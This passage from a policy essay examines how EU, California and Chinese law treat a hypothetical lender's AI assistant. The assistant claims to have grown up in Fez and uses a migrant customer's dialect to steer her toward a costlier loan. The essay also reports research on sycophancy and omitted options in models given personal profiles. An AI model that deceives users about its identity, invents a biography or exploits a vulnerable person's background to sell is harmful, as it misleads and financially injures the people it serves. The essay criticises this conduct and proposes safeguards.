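This second ban is easier to apply in one respect, because the authority need not show that Salma was less able to make an informed decision. It must still show a material effect on her behaviour and significant harm, but the Commission accepts that the same loss can be more serious for a vulnerable person. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

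### Telling her that it is an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are talking to an AI. A lender that has an assistant built and offers it under its own name counts as a provider. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but this extension did not cover the notice to users.

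Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July, the notice must state explicitly that the other party is not human, at the latest when the conversation begins. Calling the system an "assistant" or adding a line to the terms and conditions is not enough. Providers can skip the notice only when almost no doubt remains that the speaker is an AI. A human profile picture, a natural voice or a highly personalised conversation makes that harder to argue. A lender that matches its assistant to its customers will therefore find it harder to rely on this exception.

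The Commission also expects periodic reminders in conversations about financial advice that the user is talking to an AI, as well as a disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature or seems confused about it. So if Salma asks which part of Fez the assistant comes from, it should tell her that it is an AI. This is the closest the guidelines come to a rule on invented life stories. A notice in a language she reads poorly, followed by a chat in fluent Moroccan Arabic, would probably not inform her properly.

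A second duty may apply if the assistant has a computer-generated portrait. The Commission's definition of a deepfake includes realistic images of people who could plausibly exist, if viewers would mistake the images for authentic ones. A realistic portrait of an invented woman from Fez could meet that definition, in which case the lender would have to label it clearly.

Even if Salma receives all these notices, she may not learn that the lender chose the dialect to suit her or that a cheaper loan exists. The stated purpose of Article 50(1) is to let people adjust their trust and avoid relying too much on AI, but in experiments an AI label has rarely made arguments much less persuasive. The Commission stresses that a system that complies with Article 50 can still be illegal under another rule.

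The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems will not help Salma yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties cover AI that assesses creditworthiness, which may include the software that decides which loans she qualifies for.

### Data about ethnic origin and religion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveals such a trait indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of a person's partner, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation.

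Salma's name and dialect become sensitive only when the lender uses them to work out her origins. A bank has to know her name, and an assistant has to process her language to answer her. An assistant that pretends to come from Fez has evidently guessed more than "recent immigrant", though the lender might reply that it recorded only that label, which is not an ethnicity. The same rules apply if a language model makes the guess during the conversation and stores nothing, but an inspector will struggle to find any trace of the guess.

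EU rules on advertising are stricter but narrower. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with such sensitive data, even with their explicit consent. A social network that showed the lender's paid advertisement to Moroccans on the basis of such a profile would break this rule. An assistant in the lender's own app is not an online platform, so the rule doesn't cover it. For online political advertising, a separate regulation prohibits profiling based on sensitive data and permits other targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. A party that guessed voters' religion from their surnames to target paid online advertisements would break it.

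Consumer law may help Salma most. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take. The Commission notes in its guidelines on prohibited practices that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. An authority could therefore act over €50 as well as €1,050. If the lender reserved its worse offers for customers of Moroccan origin, EU law against ethnic discrimination would also apply.

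### California and China

California has two laws that might seem relevant. The older one, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear notice that the bot is artificial is a complete defence, so the lender could write "I am an AI" at the top of the chat and keep everything else, including the assistant's claim to a childhood in Fez.

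The newer law, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. It also sets duties concerning suicide, self-harm and the protection of minors. Injured individuals can sue under the law themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

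Salma probably couldn't use the companion chatbot law to challenge her loan. *SB 243*, by Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, explains that the law covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, and exempts bots used only for certain tasks, such as customer service. If the assistant wrote to her every week to chat about home, the lender would find it harder to argue that the assistant offered only customer service. But even if the law applied, it would require a notice and safety measures and would not affect the loan.

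In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a broader rule in draft measures on human-like AI services. It would prohibit providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The rule fits Salma's case fairly well and does not require significant harm. However, the draft covers only services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so a lender could argue that it does not apply to an assistant that merely gives information about loans. "Unreasonable" is also vague, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

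| Rule | Does it cover Salma's loan? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, manipulation | Possibly, because of the false home town | Needs significant harm |
| AI Act, vulnerability | Possibly, if the assistant exploited her position as a migrant | Needs significant harm |
| AI Act, AI notice | Yes | Says nothing about the price or the choice of dialect |
| GDPR | Yes, if the lender inferred her ethnic origin | Hard to detect, and explicit consent can permit it |
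| EU consumer law | Probably | Covers only commercial practices |
| California's bot law | Only if the bot hides that it is a bot | A notice is a complete defence |
| California's SB 243 | Probably not | Exempts customer service bots |
| China's draft measures | Possibly | Limited to emotional, human-like services |

### The case for adapting to her

A ban on cultural adaptation would protect Salma from the false compatriot, but it could leave her with an assistant she doesn't understand. Someone who reads the local language slowly may miss the difference between a monthly and an annual interest rate. An assistant that explains it in Moroccan Arabic could save her far more than €1,050. The EU's rules don't prevent this, and the Commission lists AI that supports the economic integration of disadvantaged people among the uses that its bans don't affect.

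Gârbacea (2026) argues more broadly for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60% prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer one with careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. The people who make these choices are mostly Western, educated and English-speaking, so a "neutral" assistant already reflects their culture. Gârbacea considers even this a form of manipulation, through homogenization instead of individual targeting.

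That stretches the word, because a blunt answer may annoy someone who would have liked a gentler one, but it doesn't bypass their judgement as an assistant posing as a compatriot might. The underlying point is still right. Refusing to adapt isn't neutral, because it shifts the burden to people whose language and habits differ most from the majority's, and they often have the least access to other advice. It is less clear how much they would gain from adaptation. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a test built from users' own reviews, emails and articles, but a better score there doesn't show that anyone made a better decision.

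Adaptation can also go wrong when a model treats a country's customs as its user's wishes. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called PACT. Each item describes a conflict between a local norm and a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for example, the custom is to wait for the host, but a guest wants to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

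The six main models differed widely. Mistral's model almost always chose the norm, while Meta's Llama allowed the preference most often. Models were more likely to insist on the norm in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. They were strictest when both people in the story came from the same country. An assistant that treats Salma as a typical Moroccan might therefore give her less freedom to depart from custom than a Dutch customer, perhaps by assuming that she should ask her family before borrowing.

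Borah and colleagues also put such situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants agreed with each other least about their own country. Three of the models, including Llama and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, chose the norm more often than people did, and one chose the preference much more often. No model closely tracked which situations people disagreed about, and the best correlation was 0.24. Telling the models a participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help. The average error in how often a model allowed the preference fell from 27.8 to 21.7 percentage points for one model but rose from 9.2 to 12.8 for another.

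Most of these models are small, and the strongest current ones may do better. The benchmark also forces a choice between two options, whereas a sensible adviser would often suggest a compromise or ask a question. And a model's tendency depended on how the researchers asked. Mistral's model was the most rigid on the benchmark, but when it answered survey questions instead, it was among the closest to people's overall balance between norm and preference. Even so, the results are a good reason to ask Salma what she wants before assuming her home town determines it.

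### An honest speaker, chosen by the user

An assistant should never present an invented life as real. It can say "I can write in Moroccan Arabic", which is true and useful, but not "I grew up in Fez". With this limit, Salma no longer gives weight to an experience nobody had. The assistant loses some warmth, since people felt more rapport with the invented peers in Oh and colleagues' study than with a plain chatbot.

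No experiment isolates how much a false biography adds to persuasion, so the case for this limit is based more on honesty than on a measured effect. The case is stronger because the limit gives up little, since a real customer from Fez could describe her own loan under her own name. The limit also needs an exception for fiction users request. Someone learning Arabic may want the assistant to play a shopkeeper in Fez, and that user is not deceived.

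Matching should also follow the user's choice instead of a guess. If Salma writes in Moroccan Arabic, an assistant that replies in Moroccan Arabic is following her lead. If it adopts a Moroccan persona because of her surname, it is guessing, and she may have taken the name from her husband. The Black men who chose a Black woman as their virtual clinician show that even a correct guess about someone's group doesn't reveal what that person wants. Gârbacea proposes letting users see, correct and delete whatever a system has learned about their preferences.

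Letting users choose also has drawbacks. Many people never open a settings menu, so those who would benefit most from another language may not find it unless the assistant offers it at the start. Choosing a persona can also increase its influence. In the research on group loyalty, people favoured their group more when they believed they had chosen it. A user's choice makes matching more respectful but may not make it safer, and a lender shouldn't treat it as permission to sell more aggressively.

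### Keeping her origins out of the sale

Companies and campaigns should not use inferred ethnicity or religion to decide what to sell people or how to win their votes. Personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the large UK experiments, so they would probably lose little by giving this up, and the limit would not make an assistant much less persuasive. The limit's main benefits are privacy and equal treatment.

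A profile can also change which options a user hears about. Wang and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in models that had personal information, also tested for this. They combined 50 invented personas with 100 requests for advice, collected all the useful suggestions the models made, and looked for ones they kept leaving out for certain personas. Profiles and stored conversations worsened this narrowing by 41.7% on average. The test doesn't show that any real user missed a good option, but for Salma the missing option would be the 8% loan.

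A language model can respond to a borrower's name even if nobody has created a field called "ethnicity". An auditor can test for this by sending the assistant the same financial details many times with different names and dialects. If Salma gets the 20% loan more often than Sophie does, the lender has a problem even if its database doesn't record ethnicity. The test costs little because it needs no human participants.

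A stronger safeguard is to have a separate program select the loans that the assistant explains. The program would choose suitable loans based on Salma's income, the loan amount and the repayment period, without seeing her name or messages. The assistant would then explain the result in her dialect, but could not change the options, their order or their prices. OpenAI applies a similar principle in its consumer products, where localization may not change the substance of facts.

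This would have prevented the worst part of Salma's conversation, but some Muslims avoid loans that charge interest, and a program with no information about a customer's religion will not suggest an alternative. Letting her ask for an interest-free product, and using that request only to find one, would solve this problem. Separation also doesn't remove all pressure, because an assistant can describe the same two loans in very different tones. The lender would also have to stop rewarding the assistant for selling the expensive one. Nobody has tested this design against an ordinary sales assistant, so the argument for it rests only on how the system works.

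### Testing who follows bad advice

To learn whether a matched assistant is safe, a developer needs to measure how often users accept wrong advice, which satisfaction ratings don't show. It also needs separate results for each cultural group. If matching raises acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points, but only in a group that makes up 5% of users, the average across all users rises by just one point, which the developer could easily overlook.

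A proper test would give people from each group the same mix of good and bad advice, from either a matched or a plain assistant, and check whether matching makes them accept more of the bad advice. If the plain assistant's users accept 30% of the bad advice, the test would need about 1,400 people per version in every group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, assuming one decision per person. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

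Such tests cost money and require data on people's ethnicity or religion, which the GDPR restricts. Volunteers can state their own group and consent to the use of that data. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new Article 4a in the AI Act, which creates a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. Article 4a could help with data from real customers if authorities accept that a difference between groups in who follows bad advice is a form of bias.

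Under the Commission's guidelines, a company whose system accidentally disadvantages poor or minority customers is not automatically exploiting them. It should be treated as exploiting them if it knows the system discriminates unlawfully, expects significant harm and does nothing. A lender might therefore prefer not to check its assistant for discrimination, but ignorance is a poor defence because the Commission also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A lender that designs its assistant to use a customer's dialect and sell expensive loans could foresee that harm quite easily.
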